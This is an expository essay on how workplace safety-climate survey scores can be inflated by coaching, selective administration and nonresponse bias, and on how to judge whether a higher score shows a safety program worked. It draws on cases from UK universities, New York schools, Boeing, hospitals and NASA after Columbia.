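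A company can attach stakes to what managers do about the results rather than to the score. The example site could publish its results to all 400 staff, ask them to name the hazards that worry them most, and pay managers a bonus for fixing them within 60 days, with an outsider checking the repairs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the bonus would then directly reward the hours spent on hazards. Managers could still steer staff towards naming hazards that are cheap to fix, but even then some hazards would get fixed.

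## Coaching staff on their answers and choosing who is asked

At the example site with 400 staff, a score of 68% means that 272 people answered favourably and 128 did not, if each person counts as one answer. The score rises to 76% if 32 of the 128 switch to favourable answers. They might switch because the site has dealt with their complaints, or because a supervisor told them what to tick, which is coaching. The score also rises to 76% if nobody switches but 42 of the 128 don't take the survey, since 272 out of 358 is 76%. If a manager arranges this, it is selective administration. Managers have a reason to try either once a bonus or a contract depends on the score.

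### Where coaching begins

Coaching can be a hint as well as an instruction, and British universities have had to decide where it starts. The UK's National Student Survey asks students to rate their courses, and league tables use the results. The Office for Students' *Procedures for investigating allegations of inappropriate influence on survey results* (2025) define inappropriate influence as anything that may encourage students to give an answer other than their true opinion. The regulator judges influence by how students perceive it, not by what the university intended.

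A foreman who tells his crew to "give us fives" is coaching them, but he may not change the climate score. If 80 of the 400 staff tick 5 instead of the 4 they had in mind, the mean rises by 0.2 points, but the percentage of favourable answers stays the same because 4 and 5 both count as favourable. He could raise that percentage by persuading people who were about to tick 3 to tick 4 or 5.

A poster campaign is harder to classify. Suppose a site puts up posters the week before the survey, listing twelve hazards it has fixed but not mentioning the survey. Staff who hadn't heard about the repairs now have a more accurate picture of the site, and since safety climate is a perception, their climate has improved. But the site chose the timing and may have left thirty open hazards off the posters. I would ask whether it would have put up the same posters if no survey were coming.

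Posters that remind staff of good safety news just before a survey may raise the score. A company can measure this effect by surveying a random half of its staff before the posters go up and the other half afterwards. With 200 people in each half, the typical chance error on the difference is nearly 5 points, so a survey at one site would detect only a large effect.

Training can raise a score by changing what people do or by teaching them the survey's vocabulary. A course might teach fitters to stop a job when a guard is missing. It might also repeat that the company has a "strong speak-up culture". If that phrase then appears in the questionnaire, staff may agree with it because they recognise it. To separate the two effects, the survey's designers can also ask about the same thing in words the trainers have never seen. If ratings rise by 10 points on the course's phrase but by 1 point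 on the plain version, most of the 10-point rise comes from staff having learned the phrase.

A lawyers' briefing before a survey or an interview could be harmless if it explains that taking part is voluntary, that answers are confidential and that people should tell the truth. Rehearsing answers with staff is coaching. A remark such as "remember that anything you write could come out in court" falls between the two. It is true and doesn't suggest a particular answer, but many people would take it as advice to write nothing critical. Under the British rule, it would count as influence if staff understood it that way. That seems right for a survey, because the score is just as wrong whether or not the lawyer meant to change it. The rule's weakness is that people don't always notice when someone has influenced them.

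The Office for Students lets universities give students facts about how it uses the results, but its examples of inappropriate influence include drawing attention to the consequences of negative answers. By analogy, a manager could tell staff that the board sees the scores, but not that the site might lose its contract over a low score, even if both are true. Other examples include giving students sample answers, advising them to avoid a particular point on the scale, and holding compulsory sessions for filling in the survey.

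Coaching can also lower scores. The British rules cover students and student organisations as well as universities, and a union official who asks members to give low ratings before pay talks is coaching them, just as the foreman is.

### Documented cases

A search for documented coaching in nuclear plants' safety surveys found no case. This is weak evidence that coaching is rare, because the search was narrow and did not cover hospitals, railways or airlines. Inspectors may also miss coaching because they are looking for something else. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks them to check whether staff at a plant feel free to raise concerns. They read the plant's policies, communications and training materials, interview staff, watch supervisors with their crews, and review the plant's own recent assessments. An inspector might by chance find an email telling staff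 what to tick, but these checks are not aimed at finding one.

The documented cases come from education. Newman (2008), in *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*, reported that students had recorded a psychology lecturer at Kingston University telling them that nobody would employ them if Kingston came bottom of the league tables. She said that if they thought something deserved a four, they should "give it a five because that's what everybody else is doing". The university called this an isolated incident, said she may not have meant it entirely literally, and planned an agreed script for staff.

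The lecturer's reasoning is hard for a university inside the system to rebut. If every university's students add a fifth of a point, the ranking stays the same, but any university whose students stop doing so falls. Kingston was not the only case. Newman mentions that London Metropolitan University's business school had told staff to show students a slide saying that their answers would affect the university's reputation and their own award. The vice-chancellor of Anglia Ruskin University had written to all staff saying that students should understand how their ratings affect the perceived value of their degrees.

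The Higher Education Funding Council for England (Hefce), which then coordinated the survey, later named this kind of message as an example of what universities must not do, according to Times Higher Education's *Linking NSS scores to job prospects is ‘inappropriate influence’, says Hefce*. Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) used a freedom of information request to find out how often Hefce had investigated. There were 30 allegations in seven years, 18 of them since 2014. In most, staff had allegedly influenced students by email, in a briefing or in some other message, but in six Hefce suspected staff of helping to fill in the answers. Hefce had concluded 27 investigations:

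- In 17, it asked the university to take specific actions.
- In six, there was too little evidence.
- In four, it judged the course's data unreliable and suppressed them.

Hefce pointed out that these numbers are very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of students surveyed. But an allegation needs a witness who knows the rules, objects and complains, so the count is a minimum. Hefce also usually asked the accused university to investigate itself, and kept the names secret so that universities would be frank. This approach may have been the only practical way to get information, but a university has little reason to look hard for evidence against itself.

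New York City's school survey carried higher stakes. The city used the results in each school's letter grade, in decisions to close schools and in principals' bonuses. *Principal Sana Nasser of Harry S. Truman HS In Trouble* (Combier, 2013) reposts a Daily News report on schools whose staff had allegedly coached students or parents. The principal of one elementary school wrote to families that "we consider anything less than ‘strongly agree’ a failure". In the same letter, he blamed the school's narrow miss of a B grade mainly on satisfied parents who hadn't filled in the survey, and urged such parents to respond.

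By April of that year the city was investigating 21 alleged cases, which officials called a negligible share of the schools that took part (The Washington Times, 2013). Chalkbeat's *Annual survey reflects sanguine views of school performance* (2012) reported that some teachers complained of pressure to answer positively, but that other schools had low response rates and high dissatisfaction, which suggests that nobody had successfully manipulated their results.

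These cases show that people in charge will coach respondents when a survey affects their pay or reputation, and that some will do so in writing. They are less useful for estimating how often coaching happens in safety surveys. Employees have more to fear from a supervisor than students have from a lecturer, which would make coaching more effective. But many companies keep their climate scores private, so managers have less to gain from it.

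### The expert panel on Boeing

The closest case in safety is ambiguous. In 2020, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law requiring experts to review how companies such as Boeing manage safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) selected the panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Boeing, a machinists' union and an engineers' union had run the surveys. The interviewees included line workers, senior executives and FAA staff.

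Some interviewees said that Boeing's legal department had given a briefing before the interviews. The panel did not report what the lawyers said or accuse Boeing of coaching anyone. Some panel members thought that Boeing employees treated the interviews as an audit, which would be a natural reaction to a briefing from company lawyers or to a panel ordered by Congress.

If the briefing was meant to produce favourable answers, it did not work very well. Interviewees told the panel that they distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system, and some described unwelcome changes in their assignments after raising concerns. Others may have held back, so the interviews may understate how many people were unhappy. The briefing came before the interviews and has no known connection with the surveys.

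The panel used the surveys mostly qualitatively, sorting responses into positive and negative and looking for the reasons behind them. Non-disclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published report. The report contains no response rates or scores, so outsiders can't check the surveys for any of the problems in this section. Being able to compare them would be useful because a company would like a high score and a union in a dispute might prefer a low one, so agreement between their surveys would be much stronger evidence than either survey alone. The panel does cite the union surveys, along with its interviews, for the finding that many employees did not know about Boeing's safety culture efforts.

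The panel recommended that Boeing run regular safety culture surveys "led and advocated by leadership", return the results promptly and track corrective actions to completion. It also recommended bringing in outside professionals to assess the company's culture. The recommendations are compatible if leaders take responsibility for acting on the results while outsiders collect the answers. If leading the survey means that managers hand out the forms to their own crews, they have an opportunity to coach them.

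Another recommendation was to measure how aware staff are of the safety culture efforts. Asking people in a survey whether they understand "Just Culture" (the principle that people can report honest mistakes without unfair punishment) could be a bad way to do this, because a course that repeats the term would raise the score. The panel looked for more than recognition of the term, and noted that some employees could name daily activities that fitted the idea. Boeing measured its safety management training by how many people had completed it, not by what they had learned.

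### Choosing the people, the site and the date

A manager can raise a score without speaking to any respondent, most simply by leaving out people who are likely to be critical, often for a reason that sounds administrative. NASA, for example, left contractors out of a safety culture survey. Suppose 80 of the 400 people at the example site are contractors, of whom 40% answer favourably, compared with 75% of the other 320. The score is 68% with the contractors and 75% without them. If the site drops them in year two because they have their own employer, their removal accounts for 7 of the 8 points the score gains.

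Leaving contractors out can be legitimate, since a company may want to know what its own employees think. If the survey included contractors in year one but not in year two, comparing the two scores is wrong, but the year-two score is still sound as long as the company describes it as a score for employees. But if contractors do the most dangerous work, a score for employees is a poor measure of the site's safety.

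Companies can choose sites in the same way. If five sites score 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, their average is 70%. If the two lowest are excused as too busy the next year, the average of the rest is 75%. The average also rises if the company closes or sells those two sites, or if participation is voluntary and low scorers opt out.

The survey date matters because perceptions change over the year. A manager might wait until a safety campaign has finished, or bring the survey forward to avoid a round of layoffs. Frequent surveys also let a manager pick a good result when there are no such events to time them around. Suppose the site surveys a different random 100 staff each quarter and true climate stays at 68% all year. The highest of the four scores will, by chance, be about 5 points too high on average. A manager who puts only that quarter in the annual report will show most of the example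 site's rise even though climate hasn't changed.

### People who don't answer

A survey can invite everyone and still miss the critics. The error that results when people who answer differ from people who don't is nonresponse bias. For any group:

respondents' mean − population mean = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The formula follows from the fact that the population mean is the average of the two groups' means, weighted by their size. The bias is zero if everyone answers, or if nonrespondents hold the same views on average as respondents. A low response rate is therefore harmless in some surveys, and results can be misleading even when the response rate is fairly high.

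Suppose the example site has a day shift and a night shift of 200 people each, and nobody changes their mind between the two years.

| | Day staff | Night staff | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Share with a favourable view | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Answered in year one | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Answered in year two | 195 | 30 | 225 |
| Score in year one | 80% | 50% | 68% |
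| Score in year two | 80% | 50% | 76% |

In year one, the response rate is 62.5% and the people who didn't answer are 60% favourable, so the bias is 0.375 × (68 − 60) = 3 points. In year two, the response rate is 56.25% and the people who didn't answer are about 50.9% favourable, so the bias is 0.4375 × (76 − 50.9) = 11 points. The increase in bias accounts for the whole 8-point rise in the score. A report that gave only the overall response rate would show a fall from 63% to 56%, which few readers would find alarming.

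A manager could cause this by handing out forms at the day shift's morning meeting and emailing a link to the night shift. It could also happen innocently if the night shift was short-staffed that month.

If the survey records which shift people work, analysts can weight each shift by its headcount, which gives 65% in both years. But the night shift's figure now comes from 30 people, so the typical chance error on the corrected score is about 5 points. Weighting also assumes that the 30 who answered think like the 170 who didn't.

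Rules about response rates don't solve the problem. The School District of Philadelphia's *District-Wide Survey Program Code of Ethics* (2022) asks school leaders to make every effort to get a high response rate but to avoid anything that may influence the answers. This is a sensible rule against coaching, but extra effort with one group influences the score even if it influences nobody's answer. If all 200 day staff but only 100 night staff respond, the response rate is 75% and the score is 70%. That is further from the true 65% than the 68% the site got with a lower response rate. The code also requires that everyone have the opportunity to fill in the survey, which helps if somebody checks this for each group.

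People who don't answer a survey are not always critical of what it measures. Chalkbeat's *Under investigation, a school gets low marks from teachers* (2010) describes a New York high school whose principal was under investigation for tampering with grades. Only 23% of the teachers took the city's survey, and 81% of those said the principal was not an effective manager. Angry teachers may have been the keenest to respond. In Britain, the National Union of Students voted in 2016 to sabotage or boycott the student survey in protest at the government's plans for it, Times Higher Education reported. A boycott would remove critics of that policy, whatever they thought of their courses.

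### When only a quarter respond

Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer would have said, but we can calculate the most extreme cases. The FAA surveyed its own aviation safety staff in late 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) describes the survey from press accounts, because the FAA did not publish it and the committee had not seen it. About a quarter of the office's roughly 7,000 staff responded, and nearly half of those respondents disagreed that the agency makes data-driven decisions on safety regardless of external pressure.

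If "nearly half" means 48%, then 840 of the roughly 1,750 people who responded disagreed. If none of the other 5,250 would have disagreed, the true share is 840 out of 7,000, or 12%. If all of them would have, it is 6,090 out of 7,000, or 87%. The data alone can't narrow this range, and its width always equals the nonresponse rate, here 75 points. The typical chance error with 1,750 respondents is only 1.2 points, so a report that gave only this error would make the result look about sixty times more precise than the range does.

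The extremes are implausible, and limiting how much non-respondents are assumed to differ from respondents gives a more useful range. If they differ by at most 20 percentage points in either direction, the bias is at most 0.75 × 20 = 15 points, and between 33% and 63% of all staff disagreed. The 20-point limit is a judgement, and readers who think fear kept many critics from responding may prefer a larger one.

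Even the lowest possible figure means that 840 people in a safety regulator doubted its independence, and focus groups in early 2020 also described strong pressure from industry. Congress later required an annual survey. A survey with a low response rate can be enough to find a problem, but it is much less useful for tracking one, since a fall from 48% to 40% the following year could come entirely from a change in who responded.

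Higher response rates narrow the range but don't remove it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016) describes a 70% response rate among the nuclear regulator's own staff as sufficient for a "reliable and valid measure". At that rate the range is still 30 points wide. If the people who didn't answer differed by 20 points from those who did, the bias would be 6 points, nearly all of the example site's rise. The claim is reasonable if the other 30% had ordinary reasons for not answering, such as being on leave, but the response rate is not evidence that they did.

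### Which traces give gaming away

Most of what gaming leaves behind in the data has an innocent explanation as well.

| Trace | Gaming that would produce it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A written or recorded instruction | Coaching | Few, though the person may have acted alone |
| More forms with the same answer throughout | Coaching, or staff filling in forms for others | Careless answers, or real contentment |
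| A sudden jump in the score | Any kind | A new manager, or real improvement |
| Response rates that rise on one shift and fall on another | Selective administration | Staff shortages, or a broken login |
| Ratings that rise only on the campaign's own phrases | Coaching through training | A program that improved only those things |

A recording or a letter is the best evidence of coaching, and the Kingston and New York cases both came to light that way. Such evidence depends on a witness, though, and coaching done in a quiet conversation at the start of a shift leaves no record.

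Uniform answers are much weaker evidence of coaching. In the British student survey, 6.1% of those who answered online in 2014 gave the same response to every question, up from 1% in 2005. Some people blamed "overzealous promotion" by universities, but tired respondents would produce the same pattern. The effect on scores is also modest. At a site with a score of 68%, if an extra 5% of respondents ticked "agree" throughout instead of answering like everyone else, the score would rise by 1.6 points.

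A sudden jump in a score is only a reason to ask questions. When a Chicago school's survey results improved sharply, WTTW News quoted a leader of the organisation that helps run the survey as saying that big jumps and drops both happen and that context matters. A new administration, for example, can change teachers' trust within a year, for better or worse.

Coaching is also very hard to detect in small groups. Suppose the 32 people who lift the site from 68% to 76% are in 16 crews of ten, where each foreman persuades two people to switch their answers. Each crew gains 20 points, but the typical chance error on the change in a crew of ten can be as large as 21 points, so none of them would stand out.

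Choosing who is asked is easier to detect than coaching, because the site has a list of its staff. Anyone can compare that list with the people invited and the number who answered in each group, and see whether contractors were left out or the night shift stopped responding. The site can publish these figures without identifying anyone, as long as the groups are not tiny. Someone from outside the site should hold the staff list and set the survey date in advance.

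To detect coaching, an assessor needs information the coach didn't control. One way to get it is to include a survey statement with a known answer, such as "We have had a fire drill in the past three months" at a site that has had none. Some staff will misremember, but if 70% of one crew agree and 10% of the others do, that crew is probably ticking favourable boxes whatever the question. Interviews can also help reveal coaching. The National Academies notes that many organisations hold focus groups after a survey to get specific examples of what the ratings mean. A crew that gives its supervisor a 5 for strictness about safety should be able to recall a job he stopped. Under the NRC's (2019) guidance on safety culture assessments, at least two assessors collect information independently from each group, which makes it harder for one friendly or hostile interviewer to determine the result.

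When there is evidence of gaming, someone has to decide what to do with the score. The Office for Students acts if, on the balance of probabilities, inappropriate influence occurred and could have materially affected the results. In a company, whether the influence could have a material effect depends on the level at which results are reported. Coaching one crew of ten can move the example site's score by at most 2.5 points, but it can completely change the score for that crew and therefore for its supervisor.

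The regulator can then suppress the results, publish the previous year's figures instead, survey some of the students again at the university's expense, or audit the university's survey material the following year. Publishing the previous year's figures would work badly for a safety survey, because a manager caught coaching would keep last year's 68% even if the honest score would have fallen to 60%. Surveying people again is better, but they may remember what the supervisor asked them to say. Leaving the score blank in the report and stating the reason gives the manager the least to gain.

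## What a higher score shows about a safety culture program

Suppose the example site with 400 staff ran a safety training program between its two surveys. Its climate score rose from 68% to 76%, and its managers conclude that the program made the site safer. Their argument needs six premises, and the effects described in the earlier sections give reason to doubt all of them.

| Premise | What can make it false |
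|---|---|
| The rise is larger than chance would produce | Random error |
| The same kinds of people answered both times | Selective administration, nonresponse bias, staff turnover |
| The questions meant the same to them | Response shift |
| They were as candid as before | Social desirability, coaching, careless answers |
| The score would not have risen anyway | Outside events, reactions to the first survey, an unusually low starting score |
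| A higher score means safer work | Hawthorne effects that fade, neglect of whatever the survey leaves out |

If each of the six premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be only 53%. But a false premise doesn't show that the program failed. For example, a response shift can hide an improvement, so a site may have become safer even if its score is poor evidence of it.

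### Ways to get a rise without a better program

The example site's score rose by two and a half times the typical chance error, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The other premises are harder to check.

Staff turnover can raise a score even if nobody changes their mind. In year one, 128 of the 400 staff gave unfavourable answers. If 30 of those 128 quit and 24 of their 30 replacements answer favourably, the score rises from 68% to 74%. True climate has also risen, in a sense, because climate is whatever the current staff perceive. But the program didn't cause the rise, and the site may have lost the people who were best at noticing hazards.

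Staff may not answer candidly when a program tells them that safety is improving and then asks them whether it is. *SAFE™ Initiative* describes a program at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Sugar Land, Texas, whose leaders changed how safety meetings worked and followed up on incidents more openly. They also helped staff understand the "positive outcomes of our safety culture", then measured the results with a staff survey. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* describes a similar design. The department surveyed its doctors and nurses in May 2017 and two weeks later began a campaign about the importance of patient safety and the possibility of reporting errors without blame.

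Both campaigns could have improved safety. But a nurse who has just heard the message also knows which answer the hospital hopes for, so surveys before and after the campaign can't show whether a higher score reflects better safety or nurses giving that answer.

Some scores would have risen without any program. Companies often start a program where the score is worst, and the worst score is usually low partly by chance. If 20 sites all have a true climate of 68% and 100 people answer at each, the lowest score will be about 59% on average. If the company runs its program at that site, the next score will probably be close to 68%, a rise of about 9 points, even if the program does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

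### What a comparison group removes

Suppose the company has a second site with 400 staff, which takes the same survey in the same weeks but doesn't run the program. Its score rises from 67% to 71%. Perhaps the company hired more maintenance staff that year, or a bad accident at a competitor made everyone more careful. The program site's gain over the comparison site is:

(76 − 68) − (71 − 67) = 4 points

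Half of the original rise, 4 points, remains. Its meaning depends on bias, which is the combined effect of everything except random error that makes a score differ from true climate. A constant bias cancels out of a rise, but a change in bias becomes part of it. A comparison group also cancels any change in bias that both sites share. For example, if everyone in the company has grown tired of surveys, both scores shift by about the same amount.

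If bias changes only at the program site, that change remains in the gain. The table gives three invented histories of the program site that all produce the same pair of scores.

| | Comparison site | Program site: bias stays the same | Program site: staff learn the expected answers | Program site: staff become franker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True climate, year one | 60% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Bias, year one | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
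| Score, year one | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| True climate, year two | 64% | 69% | 65% | 73% |
| Bias, year two | +7 | +7 | +11 | +3 |
| Score, year two | 71% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| What the program added to true climate | | 4 points | nothing | 8 points |

Few people have to learn the expected answers to produce the 4-point gain. If the program site had risen by 4 points like the comparison site, it would have reached 72%, and 112 people would still have answered unfavourably. If one in seven of them learned from the training which answer the company wanted, and gave it, 16 answers would change and the score would reach 76%. At a site with 40 crews of ten, that is two people in every five crews.

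A good program may convince staff that it is safe to criticise a supervisor, and their franker answers would then hide part of the improvement. A manager who sees no gain in the score therefore can't conclude that the program failed. Still, a program that spends weeks explaining what a good safety culture looks like seems more likely to teach staff the expected answers than to make them franker.

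The comparison also makes chance matter more, because each of the four scores has its own random error. The typical chance error on the 4-point gain is about 4.5 points, so that gain could easily be chance, though the original 8-point rise probably was not. Reducing the error to 2 points would take roughly 2,100 respondents at each site in each year. Following the same people from one survey to the next would also reduce it, because a person's two answers tend to be similar, but the survey would no longer be fully anonymous.

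A single comparison site is also a weak test because, if the program site got a new director that year, her influence would look like an effect of the program. A company with 20 sites can do better by drawing lots to choose ten that start the program this year, with the other ten starting next year. Drawing lots spreads new directors, bad winters and keen managers roughly evenly between the two groups. It also deals with regression to the mean, because low-scoring sites are equally likely to end up in either group. To separate the program's effect from that of the first survey, the company would need the four-group Solomon design.

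Randomly assigning sites to the safety program can't ensure that their staff answer the survey as candidly as staff elsewhere. A partial remedy is to give the comparison sites an equal amount of attention through a program on another topic, such as back pain. This would cancel out any warmth towards management that comes from the attention, but not the effect of program staff knowing which safety answers are expected.

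### Hospital programs with a comparison group

In some American hospitals, senior executives visit the wards and talk with staff about safety. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* reports a trial that randomly assigned clinical units to receive these visits or not. The table gives the share of nurses with a positive view of the safety climate.

| | Before | After |
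|---|---|---|
| Units with visits | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Units without visits | 64.6% | 56.5% |
| Nurses in the visited units who took part in a visit | | 72.9% |
| Nurses in the other units who took part in none | | 52.5% |

Scores rose by only 1.6 points on the visited units, which alone would suggest that the visits did almost nothing, but scores on the other units fell by 8.1 points, making the relative gain 9.7 points. The two groups did not differ significantly afterwards. If the 547 nurses who answered before and the 570 who answered after were split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the gain would be about 6 points, and more if nurses on the same unit tend to agree. The average ratings were even closer, at 78.33 and 77.93, so the difference in the percentages comes partly from where the cutoff for a positive score falls.

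The last two rows look much better for the program, with a 20-point difference that is statistically significant for the average ratings. But the nurses who took part were not chosen at random, and those who turned up for an executive's visit may have worked day shifts, liked their managers or cared more about safety to begin with. The comparison between whole units avoids this problem, so it is more reliable.

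The nurses who took part also responded more favourably to the items that the researchers had expected the visits to affect most. One of these items is the statement that the institution is doing more for patient safety than it did a year ago. A nurse who has just discussed safety with an executive can truthfully agree because the visit is itself new, so her agreement doesn't show that anything else has changed.

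The Safer Patients Initiative was a larger program, run by the Health Foundation, a British charity. Benning and colleagues (2011) evaluated its first phase by comparing four program hospitals with 18 others. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care* summarises their data, which included national staff surveys with about 3,900 respondents from the program hospitals and 3,600 from the others in each of two rounds. The evaluators also interviewed staff, checked how reliably nurses monitored patients, measured how much soap and hand rub the hospitals used, and reviewed case notes for errors.

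Only one of the 11 changes in the staff survey favoured the program hospitals. According to *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*, a review that also covers the second phase, this was the score for organisational climate, which reflects how positive staff feel about communication, involvement, innovation and patient care. In the second phase, again only one of the 13 measures stood out.

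One significant result out of 11 is weak evidence. If the program had no effect and the 11 measures were independent, there would be a 24% chance that at least one would show a significant change in the program's favour. The result may also reflect a real effect on how staff feel, which a program of this kind can influence most easily. A hospital that had measured only this score, without a comparison group, could have reported a success.

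A comparison group can also make a good program look weak. Hospitals copy each other and staff move between them, so the comparison hospitals may adopt the same practices during the study. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though patients in both are better off. A small gain over a comparison group shows that the program added little to what was happening anyway, which a buyer needs to know, but it doesn't show that the practices are useless.

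### NASA after the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. That August, an investigation board concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed as much to the accident as any technical failure.

A year after the accident, NASA hired Behavioral Science Technology (BST), a California consulting firm, to change its safety culture. According to Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract*, the contract required measurable improvement within six months and broad changes by 2007. BST ran the program, conducted the survey used to judge whether it was working, and reported the results.

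BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) describes the first survey, from February 2004. Employees at all 11 NASA locations received an email with a link to an anonymous questionnaire. About 45% of NASA's own employees answered, as did 14% of staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who are not federal employees. The survey left out contractors' staff, although some of them worked alongside NASA's. Interviewees often asked BST whether the assessment covered contractors, and BST recommended bringing them into the program later.

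NASA scored well on most topics. Among the 222 other organisations that had taken BST's survey, it ranked at the 98th percentile for willingness to speak up to a co-worker about safety, the 62nd for upward communication about safety, and the 46th for feeling that the organisation cares about its employees. BST concluded that people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. A firm trying to please its client would be unlikely to report this, although a weak starting point also gives a consultant more to improve.

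#### BST's tests for response bias

BST did more to check for nonresponse bias than many survey organisers do. It first compared respondents with NASA's whole workforce. Technicians, who gave the lowest ratings on most topics, made up 10% of the workforce but 6% of respondents. Clerical staff, who gave some of the highest ratings, were also underrepresented. Reweighting the published averages to match the workforce changes the safety climate rating by less than 0.01 on the five-point scale, so BST was right not to worry about these imbalances. But the comparison covers only characteristics that BST could compare, such as occupation and age, so it can't show whether engineers who were afraid to speak up were less likely to respond.

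BST then compared the first 10% of responses with the last 10%, on the assumption that people who answer only after several reminders resemble people who never answer. The late group rated management's credibility slightly higher (3.37 against 3.28), and the other ten differences were not significant. If the assumption is right, the people who didn't answer were, if anything, a little happier than those who did. But centre directors had also encouraged staff to respond, and someone who answers because the director asked may answer more politely.

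BST's third piece of evidence suggests the opposite. About 2.6% of respondents did not say which unit they worked in, and their ratings were 0.25 points lower on average, and 0.41 lower for management's credibility. BST called this a "red flag" and suggested that others with the same worries might not have responded at all. If all the non-respondents shared this group's views, NASA's average would be about 0.14 points too high. That is two-fifths of the difference in safety climate between the Glenn Research Center (3.68), one of the lowest-scoring centres, and the Kennedy Space Center (4.03), one of the highest.

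The true bias is probably much smaller than 0.14, because many people ignore surveys out of indifference. A constant bias would also cancel in a later comparison, but it would not cancel if response rates changed or if the worried employees became more or less worried.

#### The second survey

BST started with Glenn, the Stennis Space Center, and two directorates of the Johnson Space Center. Its staff assessed and coached managers, held workshops, and trained employees to observe how managers behaved and give them feedback. In September 2004, BST repeated the survey at these sites.

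ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005), a trade magazine article, reports that every topic improved in all three. Managers' ratings rose more than other employees'. In most places a larger share of people responded than in February. BST announced that NASA was making "solid, measurable progress", and BST's president said the process was working faster than many organisations had managed.

Many people at NASA saw less change. BST's progress report of February 2005, quoted in Government Executive, found that a significant segment of staff at the targeted centres did not perceive change, which BST said was normal at an early stage. In ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (2004), the retiring astronaut John Young recalls that nobody raised a hand when he asked about 100 people in the astronaut office whether NASA had changed its culture. A show of hands is a poor survey because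 people can see how their colleagues vote, and someone who had noticed some progress might still not say that the culture had changed. The program at Johnson had also covered only two directorates, so Young's colleagues may not have taken part.

NASA ended the contract in June 2005, after paying about $4.5 million of a possible $10 million. Officials gave no specific reason. NASA had a new administrator and may have had other priorities, so the decision is not good evidence of whether the program worked.

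An independent group that monitored NASA's safety work after the accident published its final report that August. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go* reports that the group as a whole found significant progress, but seven of its 26 members wrote that NASA still put schedule ahead of safety.

#### Checking the premises at NASA

Chance is unlikely to explain a rise on every topic at three centres. But in a large survey, even a small rise can count as "measurable improvement". If 400 people answer each time, and their ratings vary as much as in Keiser and Payne's American sample, a rise of about 0.1 points on the five-point scale is statistically significant. NASA (2004) warned readers of the first results not to mistake normal variation between samples for a meaningful difference.

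The change in response rates probably matters little. If late respondents are slightly more favourable, as they were in BST's first survey, reaching more of them would raise the score by a few hundredths of a point at most. New recruits could add a little more. In the same survey, people with up to five years at NASA rated management's credibility at 3.49, and those with six to ten years at 3.30. If newcomers had replaced a tenth of the staff between the surveys, the average would have risen by about 0.02.

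The weakest premise is that employees answered candidly. The first survey had found that people were afraid to speak up, and after its release a senior official, James Jennings, said in Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004), "If we can't change the people, we'll change out the people." Employees who read this, especially managers, had a new reason to give favourable answers. BST attributed the managers' larger rise to its early focus on them, which is reasonable. But managers were also the people who had sat through the coaching, knew what the firm was looking for, and had the most to lose if the program failed.

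The larger rise is also a problem for BST for another reason. In its first report, BST praised NASA because managers and other employees gave similar ratings, which BST took to mean that managers understood how their staff saw things. Managers had already given higher ratings than other employees on safety climate, management's credibility and concern for employees. If managers' ratings then rose more on these topics, the gap between the two groups widened.

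BST also measured how often trained observers saw managers using the behaviours it recommended, and the rate rose. This is better evidence than an opinion, but the managers knew who was observing them and why. Staff in the Taiwanese hospital cleaned their hands far more often in front of observers they knew about than in front of secret ones, and the NASA managers probably reacted similarly.

BST could have checked whether the scores would have risen anyway. Its plan had mentioned surveying "possibly" one more centre as a control group, but ISHN's account compares each centre only with its own February scores. BST had already surveyed every NASA location, so emailing the survey again to staff at Langley or Marshall, two centres outside the pilot, would have taken very little effort.

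There were good reasons to expect scores to rise elsewhere too. NASA was preparing to fly the shuttle again, and its leaders were constantly talking about safety. BST wrote in its first report that climate often changes quickly after an accident while the underlying culture may not, and that NASA's climate was already "strong and favorable". Regression to the mean may also have raised scores a little at Glenn and Stennis, which started low, although Johnson started high and rose as well.

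Staff at the three centres rated safety higher in September than in February, and some of the improvement was probably real. The independent group's report supports that view, but neither the group nor the survey could show how much of the change came from BST.

BST's conflict of interest doesn't make its figures false. But in *Outside Firm Says NASA's Culture is Improving*, Malik quotes the firm's chairman as saying in August 2004 that BST had seen "a definite improvement" in communication. It would have been uncomfortable for the firm to announce a few weeks later that scores had fallen in the September survey. An independent body could have run that survey without the same pressure, which would have given NASA a more convincing result even if the numbers were the same.

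### Whether a higher score means safer work

Even a real rise in safety climate is useful mainly if it leads to fewer accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist et al., 2009), a meta-analysis, found that group safety climate had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than any other factor examined, including safety knowledge, motivation and personality. Knowledge and motivation had the strongest associations with safe behaviour, with climate close behind.

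The best argument for taking climate scores seriously is that they track injuries more closely than a measure of what workers know. That would be unlikely if the scores were mostly flattery and noise. The biases described in earlier sections are probably often similar enough between workplaces that the scores still reflect real differences.

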